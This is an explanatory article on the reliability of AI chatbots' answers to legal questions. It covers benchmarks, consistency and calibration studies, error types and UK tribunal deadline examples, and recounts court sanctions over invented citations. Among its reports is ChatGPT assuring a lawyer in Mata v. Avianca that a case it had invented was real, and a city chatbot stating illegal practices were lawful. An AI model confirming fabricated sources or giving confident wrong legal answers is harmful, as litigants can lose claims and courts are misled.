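# Reliability of AI answers to legal questions: errors in legal advice and the benchmarks that test for them

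## What must be right in an answer to a legal question?

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people now ask them questions they might once have taken to a lawyer, an advice charity or a search engine, such as whether an employer may dismiss them, what a court letter means, or how to get their money back for a faulty car. Lawyers also use them for research and drafting. The answers come quickly, cost little and read well, but some are wrong. Someone who acts on a wrong answer about the law can lose a claim or a home, and a lawyer can lose their licence to practise.

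According to Clio's *Legal Trends Report* (2026), 24% of US adults have used AI to answer a legal question, another 40% would consider it, and 46% of consumers would consult AI before contacting a lawyer. Clio sells software to law firms and has a commercial interest in the trend. Outside the industry, the legal charity JUSTICE and a research group, the Administrative Fairness Lab, surveyed 3,287 people online in the UK in December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among 18- to 24-year-olds with a recent dispute and 10% among those aged 55 to 64.

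Clio's figure includes anyone who has ever asked AI a legal question for any reason, while JUSTICE's survey counted only people who took a real and recent dispute to a chatbot, about 7% of its whole sample. Only 6% of these users relied on the chatbot alone, but chatbot users as a group were less likely than other people with disputes to have asked a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%).

Legal questions often matter a great deal to the people who ask them. A Stanford research group analysed Claude conversations from April and May 2026, using data from Anthropic, which makes Claude. The group found that people were most likely to hand over consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions.

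### Information and advice

American court staff may not give legal advice, so the courts have a working definition of it. *Legal advice vs. legal information*, a short guide from the National Center for State Courts, describes legal information as the rules of the court and a person's options, and legal advice as strategy, or what that person should do to get the best outcome.

*Legal Information vs. Legal Advice* (2022), whose author first proposed the distinction to the courts in 1995, offers the rule of thumb that court staff can answer questions that begin with "who", "what", "when", "where" or "how", but not "should" or "whether" questions. A clerk may give someone a copy of a statute but not interpret it for the facts of their case, and may explain the options but not recommend one. Thirty-eight states and the District of Columbia have adopted policies or training along these lines.

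Courts distinguish legal information from legal advice to stay impartial between the two sides, but the distinction does not separate safe answers from risky ones. A clerk who gives the wrong filing date has given only information, yet the litigant may still lose the case because of it.

People who turn to a chatbot tend to want both legal information and advice on what to do. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of its sampled conversations, people asked what they should do, not counting requests for general information. Law was one of the nine subjects into which the researchers sorted these conversations. Some users said they were asking Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) quotes a typical message from its survey: "My landlord is claiming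 for all of my deposit […] What do i do?" A clerk could only explain the options and the forms, but the tenant is also asking which option to take.

### One dispute, step by step

Suppose a tenant has moved out of a flat and the landlord has kept the whole deposit, writing only that it went on "cleaning and damage". Suppose also that the local statute gives a landlord 30 days from the end of the tenancy to return the deposit or send an itemised list of deductions, and that a landlord who does neither loses the right to deduct anything. This fictional rule illustrates what an adviser has to get right.

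Answering a legal question starts with the facts, such as when the tenant left, what the landlord sent and on what date, and whether there are photographs. Clients often leave out the deciding fact because they do not realize it is decisive. *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) gives the example of a business owner who asks whether a late shipment lets her cancel a supply contract. A chatbot might point her to the right clause. But the advice could change if she had agreed by email to wait another week, and the chatbot cannot take that email into account if she does not think to mention it.

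An answer must also apply the law of the right jurisdiction, the place whose law governs the question. Scotland and England have separate housing law, and every American state has its own. The tenant's message, as JUSTICE prints it, doesn't include a location. Davies, who practises criminal law in Kansas, imagines a chatbot offering a client charged there an encouraging ruling from Tennessee. Keating and Gosling (2026) wrote *AI in Legal Services* for the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales. They found that people worried about answers based on the law of the wrong jurisdiction, and about law that was out of date.

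Second, the answer must apply the version of the rule that governs the case. If the legislature cut the landlord's time from 60 days to 30 last January, the date of the events usually determines which limit applies. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on a change of this kind in early 2026. Indian judges once had discretion over whether to grant specific performance, a court order to carry out a contract, but a 2018 statute normally requires them to grant it. On ten cases about this reform and related developments, ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2) gave the right verdict in 70%, Perplexity in 60% and Meta AI in 50%. On the 20 cases about contract formation, where the law is old and settled, accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%. The researchers suspect that the many older judgments in the training text outweigh the newer statute, but they could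 not look inside the models to check. The sample is also small, so a single answer on the ten reform cases changes a chatbot's score by ten points.

Rules have exceptions. The 30-day limit, for example, may not protect a tenant who left no forwarding address, or may not bind a landlord who lives in the same building. The adviser then has to apply the rule, which is giving advice rather than information, so a court clerk must not do it. In this case, the adviser has to decide whether "cleaning and damage" is an itemised list. The statute may not say, and the answer may depend on how local judges have read similar words.

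The answer must also get the procedure and deadline right. The tenant needs to know whether to write to the landlord first, which court or complaints scheme handles the claim, what evidence to bring, and the last day for filing. A tenant who has the better case on every other point may still recover nothing if they file a week late.

Because the steps form a chain, small error rates compound. An adviser who gets each of the seven steps right 95% of the time, and whose errors are independent, gets all seven right in about 70% of cases (0.95 to the seventh power). Real errors are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it shows how a system can know a great deal of law and still often give a flawed answer.

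### How a model answers, and how researchers test it

A language model is trained on a very large body of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It then builds an answer piece by piece. Further training makes the answers more useful, and many current models write out their reasoning before they reply. None of these steps involves looking up the law. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out two consequences. Because the model is trained to continue text, it does not by default abstain, which means declining to answer or asking for a missing fact. And when a user asks how sure it is, the reply is also predicted text, shaped by how people express confidence and not by how often they are right.

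In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a collection of texts, such as statutes, judgments or the web, and then writes its answer from what it found. The answer can then use a law passed after the model's training, and the reader has a source to check. But the search may return the wrong text, or the model may misread the right one. Perplexity, which searches the live web before answering, was wrong on four of the ten cases about the Indian reform and related matters.

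Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed scoring method. The easiest format to score is multiple choice, because a program can check the answers. JEC-QA, a 2019 multiple-choice dataset, contains 26,365 Chinese law questions from the judicial examination and practice websites. The writer of such a question has already done much of an adviser's work by supplying the relevant facts and making the jurisdiction clear, and nobody has to file anything.

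In other tests, the model responds in its own words and is graded against a rubric, a list of points that the answer should contain or avoid, each worth a stated number of marks. A rubric can give marks for an exception or a deadline that no multiple-choice option mentions. But it needs a grader, which is often a second language model, called an AI judge.

Simulated consultation comes closest to the tenant's situation. *DLawBench* (2026), which covers Chinese and US law, prepares two versions of each case. A simulated client speaks from the version the client believes, and the version in the court record serves as the reference for marking. The model under test interviews the client and then writes a legal memo. Rubrics written by legal experts score how well it gathered the facts and reasoned, and whether it supported its claims. A model that never asks about the email loses marks here,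 whereas a multiple-choice question would have supplied that fact.

### Reliability is more than average accuracy

Two systems can each answer 90 out of 100 legal questions correctly but deserve very different degrees of trust. One might fail only on recently amended statutes and warn the user when it does, while the other might fail on a different ten questions each time and always sound confident. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation, nuclear power and car engineering to define four aspects of reliability that average accuracy leaves out: consistency (the same result when a task is repeated), robustness (stable performance when conditions or wording change), predictability (confidence that matches accuracy) and safety (limits on how bad a failure can be). They tested 15 models as agents, systems that carry out tasks with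 software tools, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

A reliable system for legal questions is usually right, gives the same answer however the user words the question, signals doubt where it is likely to be wrong, and makes few errors that are both harmful and hard to notice.

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task several times and taking the share of successful runs, *p*. The consistency score for the task is (2*p* − 1)². A model scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time, so a high consistency score does not show that a model is accurate.

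Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether models give the same answer when a legal question is repeated. They took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, changed the names, and asked three models which side should win. They put each question to each model 20 times in identical words, with the randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. These 2024 models have since been replaced by their makers, and the questions were chosen to be hard, as the judges' own disagreement shows. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them; the answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. A user who asks only once sees just one side, so the most useful answer to such a question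 would be that the case could go either way.

Rewording a legal question can also change a model's verdict, even when the facts and legal authority stay the same. In *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), this happened in 13.8% to 23.3% of cases, depending on the model. The test used only about 30 cases and five small open models, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is in the leading systems.

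The evidence on whether models signal doubt is mixed. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), which is not about law, found that models' stated confidence rose with their accuracy, but that overconfidence grew with difficulty on a task with graded difficulty levels. In law, John and colleagues asked their three chatbots to rate their own confidence from 1 to 10 and counted the wrong verdicts rated 9 or 10. Meta AI gave such verdicts in 31.7% of the 60 cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions, which told each chatbot to act as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, may have raised the ratings. Even so, a high rating from Meta AI was not a good reason for a user to skip checking its verdict.

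Severity needs separate treatment because some errors do much more harm than others. The wrong name for a form may waste the tenant's afternoon, while the wrong filing date may lose the tenant the whole deposit. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI agents, where most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average would make a system look excellent if it behaved well 99% of the time and did terrible damage in the remaining 1%.

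The harm an error does also depends on whether anyone catches it. A citation to a case that does not exist is fairly easy to expose by looking it up, but a misdescription of a real case is harder to catch. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study with American public defenders, one lawyer described asking commercial legal research tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. An answer might sound reasonable and cite a case, but the lawyer, who knew to read the judgment, would find that it did not match the tool's description. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people who represent themselves in court are the least equipped to detect such an error and the most likely to ask questions in a form that produces one. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Reddit users check legal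 advice from AI, found that only a minority verified it by comparing several models. Other users acted on advice because it looked like a lawyer's work and reassured them.

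## Which errors in legal advice do harm?

The seriousness of an error in legal advice depends on whether a reader without legal training could detect it, whether anyone can undo it, and who bears the loss.

Employment law in Great Britain offers examples of most kinds of error. Employees who believe they lost their job unfairly take their claim to an employment tribunal, a specialist court. The deadline for most claims changed on 1 October 2026.

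### Invented and misdescribed sources

Case names follow a pattern of two parties, a year and a court, so a language model can produce a name that fits the pattern but belongs to no real case. Models seem to invent judgments more readily than statutes. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had a law graduate check every law and precedent that GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus mentioned in 189 examination answers. The graduate counted a mention as a hallucination if the name or number did not match a real source, or if a quotation contradicted its source. By that definition, 66.9% of the mentions of precedents were hallucinations, against 14.8% of the mentions of laws. The gap may arise because many texts repeat the number of an important statute, while few discuss any one judgment. Newer models have since replaced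 the three that were tested.

A layperson can search a free database of judgments and find out within minutes that a case was invented. The case is easy to remove before anyone files a document citing it. After that, whoever filed the document has to answer to the court, and the opponent may already have paid a lawyer to look for the case.

Misdescriptions of real cases are the harder kind of error to catch, and they can arise in two ways. The model may have seen the case discussed alongside the topic and make up a ruling that fits the question, or it may read the judgment and mistake the losing side's argument for the decision. Irish Legal News' *Northern Ireland employment judge in AI warning* describes a claimant whose judge had pointed him to a 2022 judgment and warned that it might present difficulties for him. The claimant relied on an AI answer that wrongly described the outcome as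 helpful to him. The tribunal dismissed his claim because it was out of time.

Looking up the case can make things worse here. Davies notes that a reader who finds the case on a court's website may feel reassured, even though only a close reading would show what the judge decided.

Readers can miss an error even when they check a claim closely against the decision it cites. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, assembled 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court. Language models were given the full text of the decision and had to label each claim as supported by it, refuted by it, or not found in it. Some of the false claims reversed the outcome, while others changed "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" or credited the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge. The strongest models reached 97% accuracy, but missing support was harder for models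 to detect than direct contradiction. The same may well be true for human readers, since a decision that doesn't address a point contains no sentence that proves the claim wrong.

### Law from the wrong place or the wrong date

If a conversation doesn't establish which place's law applies, a model has to infer it from the wording of the question, and its answer may favour the places that its training text covers most. The differences between places can be easy to miss. Suppose an employer ends a contract on 20 October 2026 without paying the notice pay it owes. According to Acas, the public body that claimants must notify before they go to a tribunal, the new, longer time limit for breach of contract claims took effect in Scotland on 9 November, more than five weeks after it did in England. An employee in Carlisle therefore has until 19 April 2027 to notify Acas, but one in Glasgow has only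 until 19 January. If a model gives the Glasgow employee the April deadline, the employee can detect the error if the answer mentions England, but has no clue to it if the answer refers only to "UK law".

Training text can contain more about old law than about a recent reform, as may have been the case in the Indian contract study. The UK government's *Final stage impact assessment* for the change counts about 148 employment rights that had a three-month limit, and years of guidance, judgments and news articles repeat that limit. A model that relies on its training may therefore give the old limit.

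Searching the web helps only if the search returns an up-to-date page. Thompsons, a law firm that acts for trade unions, stated on its website that breach of contract claims would keep the three-month limit after the coming reform. Seery (2026), in *Parliament approves extension of Employment Tribunal time limits to six months*, later reported on the same website that Parliament had approved an order on those claims too. A search could return either page. *Unfair dismissal rights*, a government guidance page, gives the limit for notifying Acas as "usually 3 months minus 1 day", which is right for someone who lost their job in September 2026 but wrong for someone who lost it in October. A lay reader who checked an answer giving the old limit against that page would find an official source that seemed to confirm it.

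### Procedure, and one deadline worked through

Procedural errors include the wrong deadline, the wrong court, a faulty form, and a mistake about who may sue. People made all of these errors long before chatbots existed. In the Employment Tribunals' *Ms Renata Stochmal v Vinci Construction Terrassement UK Ltd* (2025), the judge dismissed one claim because it was late and another because the tribunal had no power to hear a complaint about personal data. The judge also recorded that the claimant had worked for the company for less than the two years required for most unfair dismissal claims. That minimum will fall to six months on 1 January 2027, according to Forbes Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026).

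Language models are prone to procedural errors because much of procedure is arbitrary. A court's email address, for example, can't be derived from legal principles, and a model that has not learned the address may make up a plausible one, just as it may make up a case name. Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes an Australian company that wanted to challenge the seizure of fireworks worth $80,000. The company asked ChatGPT how to lodge its application and, a day before the deadline, emailed the application to the address ChatGPT gave, which did not exist. The commissioner refused to treat the application as valid or to allow more time. The company will lose the fireworks and must also pay for their destruction, which is estimated to cost more than $100,000.

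Some procedural errors do not end a claim. In a judgment published by the National Archives, a Ms Cohen had submitted a claim form on 22 March 2021 with the wrong Acas reference number. Her claim did not become valid until 16 July, but the tribunal extended the time limit, so her case could continue.

The deadline for tribunal claims shows how much the direction of an error matters. The Employment Rights Act 2025 and related regulations lengthened the limit for most claims from three months to six. Acas gives 1 October 2026 as the starting date. Hansard's *Draft Employment Tribunal (Extension of Time Limits) (Miscellaneous Amendments and Transitional Provisions)* (2026) records that the minister Kate Dearden gave a parliamentary committee the same date in June and confirmed that the three-month limit still applies to claims about earlier events.

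Suppose two colleagues lose their jobs without notice, Ana on 30 September 2026 and Ben on 1 October. Ana has three calendar months less one day to notify Acas, so she has until the end of 29 December 2026. Ben has six calendar months less one day, so he has until the end of 31 March 2027, 92 days after Ana's deadline.

Suppose a chatbot applies the new limit to Ana and gives her a deadline of 29 March 2027, which is 90 days too late. She spends January negotiating with her employer, notifies Acas in February and learns that her time ran out before the new year. Notifying Acas in time would have paused the time limit while Acas tried to broker a settlement, but a late notification doesn't. Littler's *UK: Changes to Acas Early Conciliation from 26 November 2026* puts the conciliation period at 12 weeks. A judge can still accept a late claim, but Acas warns that in most cases tribunals enforce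 the limits strictly. Ana may lose a good case without any judge considering whether her dismissal was fair.

If the chatbot instead applies the old limit to Ben, it gives him a deadline of 31 December 2026, which is 90 days too early. If he asks in November, he will hurry. He may notify Acas before his internal appeal has finished, and he will have less time to take advice. Dearden told the committee that the three-month limit had led to rushed claims, so the haste does some harm, but Ben can still bring his claim. If he asks in mid-January, the same answer would make him think he was too late, and he might abandon his claim when he still had more than ten weeks to bring it.

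An adviser who cannot establish the date should therefore give the earlier deadline and add that a later one may apply if the earlier has passed. Lawyers find these calculations difficult too. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom: Correctly calculating employment tribunal time limits remains elusive* describes repeated trouble working out how much time conciliation adds.

### Misapplied rules, missing facts and false premises

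An answer can state the right rule but leave out an exception. Texts often repeat a general rule without its exceptions, so a model has been trained on many examples of the rule alone. In some unfair dismissal cases, for example, an employee can ask the tribunal for interim relief, which can help with money problems while the case goes on. *Employment tribunal time limits*, an earlier version of Acas' guidance, gives a seven-day limit for that request. If a chatbot told Ben on 2 October only that he had until 31 March, the date would be right for his main claim, but he could miss the chance of interim relief because nothing in the answer would alert him to the shorter limit.

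A model may also state an exception too broadly. A tribunal can hear a late unfair dismissal claim if it was not reasonably practicable to bring it in time, and it is easy to misstate this as "you can claim late if you didn't know about the deadline". The Law Society of Scotland's *Time limits in employment tribunals* describes a case in which a tribunal applied the exception too broadly. It accepted a late claim from a man with dyslexia who had not known the limit and was under investigation by his professional regulator, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal overturned the decision. Nobody can appeal against a chatbot's answer, whereas an appeal can correct a judge's error, though it takes time and money.

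Giving a model the correct law does not stop it from misapplying that law. Choi and colleagues ran their examination questions with and without the relevant statutes in the prompt, and law professors commented on some of the answers. With the statutes supplied, complaints about missing or wrong statutes fell from 11 of 32 answers to 6 of 36. Complaints about weak application of the law to the facts barely changed, from 10 of 32 to 10 of 36.

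Sometimes an answer is wrong because the user left out a fact and the chatbot did not request it. A third colleague, Chloe, writes that her employer dismissed her on 15 September 2026. A chatbot that counts the time limit from that date would give her until 14 December. But her letter gave four weeks' notice, and in most cases the time limit starts on the last day of the notice period. Chloe's job ended on 13 October, so the new limit applies and she has until 12 April 2027. She did not know that the notice mattered, so she cannot tell that the answer is wrong.

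Lawyers can miss a decisive fact too. In *D Kaur v Birmingham City Council*, a judgment published by the National Archives, a woman's solicitors sent the council a letter of claim in September 2022. They learned only from the council's reply, four months later, that she had already brought and withdrawn a tribunal claim. When they asked her about it, she said she "didn't realise this was important". A solicitor can change course after receiving the other side's reply, but a chatbot has only the information its user provides.

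A false premise is a mistaken assumption in the user's question. An employee who has made a formal complaint at work might ask, "How long after my grievance decision do I have to make a claim?" The question assumes that the time limit starts with the decision, but Acas makes clear that it keeps running while the grievance is being decided. A model trained to continue text and be helpful may answer without correcting the assumption. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that this is probably the most likely bad outcome for people without lawyers, though it offers no measurement.

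People also get this belief from other people. In *Jacqueline Cross v NHS Somerset Clinical Commissioning Group* (2024), another National Archives judgment, a woman without a lawyer believed after a phone call with an Acas officer that she had to wait for her grievance outcome. By the time her employer replied, the deadline for her claim had passed. The appeal judge held that the first judge had erred in deciding whether her mistake was reasonable.

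### Comparing the harm

The ratings in this table are judgements drawn from examples like these, not measurements.

| Error | Can a lay reader detect it? | Can anyone undo it? | Who usually bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Yes, by searching for it | Easily before filing, only partly afterwards | Whoever filed it, and the opponent who had to look for it |
| Real source, misdescribed | Only by reading the source closely | Usually, until a hearing or settlement | The person whose case rests on it |
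| Law from the wrong place | Yes, if the answer names the place | Until the person acts or a deadline passes | The person who asked |
| Law from the wrong date | With difficulty, since old official pages may agree | Until the person acts or a deadline passes | The person who asked |
| Misread procedure | Often, by checking with the court or an official body | Often not, once the deadline has passed | The person who asked, sometimes the whole claim |
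| Missed element or exception | Rarely | Sometimes, if a lawyer or judge notices | The person who asked |
| Decisive fact never asked for | Almost never | If the fact comes out in time | The person who asked |
| False premise accepted | Almost never, because the reader shares it | If someone corrects it in time | The person who asked |

Readers can check what an answer contains much more easily than what it leaves out. They can search for an invented case by name, but they have nothing to search for when an exception is missing. Whether a mistake can be undone depends less on its type than on when it is corrected, because any mistake in the table can become permanent if a deadline passes first.

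The loss also depends on who gave the advice. A client whose solicitor misses a deadline can claim against the solicitor, who is insured against such claims, whereas Ana would have no insured adviser to claim against. Bad advice can also harm people other than the person who relies on it. HCAMag's *FWC slams AI-generated application after ChatGPT-drafted dismissal claim* describes an Australian worker who used ChatGPT to prepare a claim almost two and a half years after his job had ended. The employment commission refused to extend the time limit, called the proceedings "hopeless" and objected that they had wasted its own resources and the employer's.

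### How researchers classify the same errors

Researchers mostly classify errors by where they arise, not by the harm they do. The most detailed recent classification is in *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 3,414 questions on Chinese law for AI agents that use search and other tools. Of its 27 types of error, 19 are errors about the law or the facts, such as citing non-existent sources, misapplying real ones, ignoring exceptions, getting deadlines wrong and leaving out facts. The other eight are errors in how the agent worked, such as misreading a search result or reaching a conclusion too early.

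Several of these classes are narrower than the eight errors in the table. For example, the typology has separate classes for confusing a higher-ranking source with a lower one and for mixing up the parties. But it has no separate class for applying another country's law, applying superseded law or accepting a false premise. Its "jurisdiction error" means choosing the wrong court, and its "fact omission" means dropping a material fact, not failing to ask for one. These gaps make sense in a benchmark that covers a single legal system and draws largely on examination questions and existing tests. They matter more for members of the public, who often leave out both the place and the decisive fact in their questions.

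Zhou and colleagues also found that wrong deadlines and wrong routes of appeal or remedy appeared together 2.82 times as often as they would if the two were unrelated. Someone who spots one procedural error in an answer therefore has good reason to distrust the rest of the procedure. On questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68% of the correct responses contained at least one error of law or fact in their reasoning. The systems tested ran on models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the researchers had kept only those fixed-answer questions that six other models always got wrong, so the figure does not describe everyday use. Still, a wrong reason can do harm even when the answer is right. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells Ben that he has until 31 March, but says this is because "all claims now have six months". Ben is not harmed, but if he passes the rule on to Ana, whose claim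 has a shorter time limit, she could miss her deadline.

Other schemes are narrower. Choi and colleagues counted only false laws and precedents, so an essay that missed a decisive exception could still be counted as having no hallucinations. Demir and Canbaz compare each claim with a single decision, so a claim that matches an outdated decision would count as supported. A low hallucination rate under either scheme is little evidence that a model handles deadlines, missing facts or false premises well.

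### Why invented citations draw the most attention

Invented citations are easy to prove because a judge can check whether a case exists without an expert. They also tend to appear in court documents, where opponents have good reason to look them up and a judge may respond with a public ruling and a penalty. Journalists can report the ruling, and at least two public trackers collect such incidents. An invented case also strongly suggests that AI was used, because lawyers rarely make one up by accident, whereas people have always missed deadlines and misread judgments without AI.

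Most other errors leave no such record. If Ben abandons his claim in January because a chatbot gave him the old time limit, no court will hear of it. If Ana files late, the judgment may record that she missed the deadline without mentioning where she got the date. Published incidents therefore overstate the share of invented citations among all errors, and nobody can tell from them how often people lose claims because of wrong deadlines or missing facts.

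The check is easy only if someone searches a database. In Demir and Canbaz's test, the largest drop in the models' performance came from plausible but fabricated citations, which were claims that a decision had dealt with a relevant precedent it never mentioned. Searching for the precedent's name would not expose such a claim, since the precedent may well exist. The reader would have to read the whole decision to find that the precedent is never mentioned.

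## What has happened when people relied on wrong answers?

In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers and their firm for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. It became the first widely known case of its kind. The lawyers represented a man suing the airline Avianca over an injury, and they needed precedents to stop the judge from dismissing his claim. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's online database of such rulings, reports that the lawyers said they used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, complete with quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the judge challenged the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

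One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, notes in *Oregon AI Sanction*, its analysis of several such rulings, that the lawyer's accounts of when and why he had asked kept changing. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to write to their client and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented decision. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that appeals courts now quote to other lawyers Castel's statement that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

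### The count so far

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started the database in spring 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. It held 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up, usually a fake citation. He also includes some decisions in which one side alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it, which he calls a judgement call. He does not try to list every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

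Most entries worldwide involve self-represented litigants, people who conduct a court case without a lawyer, but Hicks puts the number involving lawyers at more than 800. The most exact split is for the United States, which accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 entries when Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October 2026. Of the American entries, 885 (59%) involved self-represented litigants and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Some judges imposed no punishment and only gave a warning or demanded an explanation. Among the entries involving lawyers, 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, and 116 recorded a professional sanction.

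In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of cases, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64% of them to self-represented litigants and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee's criteria for including a case are looser than Charlotin's, and his list includes suspected and disputed cases.

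The number of cases per quarter may have peaked. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better models and tools. But the fourth quarter was little more than half over, and the latest figures may still rise as he finds older decisions. His total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 cases he had for the fourth quarter, so some of the additions were probably earlier rulings.

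### A winery and a $12.6 million claim

The largest US penalty in the database comes from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. *A Family Feud at an Oregon Winery Turns to Vinegar* (Groce, 2026) summarises a New York Times report on the case. Joanne Couvrette sued two of her brothers for $12.6 million on behalf of their mother's estate, accusing them of manipulating their mother. A California lawyer represented her for free because his son was dating her daughter.

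According to Vaquill's analysis of the court's orders, Couvrette's side asked the judge in January 2025 to decide the case without a trial, in a brief that cited two nonexistent cases. A second brief, in April, cited seven more. On the same day, the brothers' lawyers pointed out the first two and suggested that AI had invented them. Couvrette's side still filed a third brief in May, with another six. Her lawyer then submitted corrected versions that left out the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. The judge called this an attempted "coverup".

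In December 2025, the judge fined the California lawyer $15,500, charging $500 for each of the 15 nonexistent cases and $1,000 for each of eight false quotations. In March 2026, he added $94,704.38 for the brothers' legal fees, bringing the total to $110,204.38. The California lawyer had to pay 85% of the legal fees. An Oregon lawyer who was meant to take part in the case, but had barely looked at the briefs, had to pay the rest. The judge explained that a fixed fine for each fake would not be enough, because a lawyer might decide that leaving the research to a chatbot was worth the risk.

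Couvrette lost far more than her lawyers did, because the judge permanently dismissed her claims without deciding whether her brothers had done anything wrong. He found that she shared responsibility for the briefs, citing evidence that she had probably used AI to draft them herself. According to the ABA Journal, neither she nor her lawyer gave the judge an explanation, despite several opportunities. In July 2026 the lawyer told the court that he had never used AI. The same month, Couvrette's side appealed later rulings in the case.

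### State Farm and the citation check that did not happen

A homeowner whose house was damaged by fire in 2020 sued the insurer State Farm in Los Angeles. On 7 August 2026, her lawyers told the court that they could not find some of the cases State Farm's outside law firm had cited. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, the firm reviewed its work and found seven nonexistent cases across eight filings, along with wrong case names and quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions.

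The lawyer who had used AI had used Irys, a product built for legal work, rather than a general chatbot. She said she had mistakenly believed that it was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a standard database of American law, and that it checked its own citations. Brinsa notes that the current documentation for Irys lists citation checking as a separate function, although this does not establish what the lawyer saw or which features she had.

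The firm apologised and filed corrected versions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658*. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* reports the penalty, which was one cent below the amount that requires notice to the State Bar of California, which licenses lawyers there. The homeowner said in a court filing that her family had gone bankrupt and lost the house to foreclosure. If her lawyers had not looked up the citations, the judge might have ruled against her based on cases that did not exist.

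### Other people who paid

A client can suffer for a mistake that only their lawyer made. *Federal Judge Removes All Four Lawyers From Case Over Fake AI Citations* (Tjan, 2026) describes a contract dispute between a lawyer and the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, in which both sides filed invented citations. The judge cancelled the trial planned for March 2026. In June she removed all four lawyers, imposed $8,000 in fines and barred two of them from the district's federal courts for two years.

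Judges can dismiss the cases of people who represent themselves. Eight days before the *Mata* ruling, a court in Maine dismissed one such litigant's complaint, which cited two invented cases, and ordered the litigant to pay legal fees and costs. Fabricated citations also affect other people waiting for a court date. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) quotes the state's chief justice as saying that the time judges spend on fabricated arguments "comes at the expense of other cases".

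A senior prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

Lawyers who hide their reliance on wrong AI answers tend to fare worse than those who admit it. In June 2026, the federal appeals court for the western United States fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The judges said the lawyers might have received a lighter penalty if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised. According to the law firm Steptoe, the judges saw "no upside" in passing off something an AI had made up as a typing error.

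### Advice that never reached a court

In 2023, New York City launched an official chatbot to help business owners understand the city's rules. The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, tested it in March 2024. The chatbot told users that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in New York. Owners had good reason to trust these answers because they came from the city, which enforces many of these rules. The mayor at the time, Eric Adams, acknowledged errors but kept the chatbot online. The Markup found the wrong answers by asking questions itself, so its report does not show whether any business acted on them.

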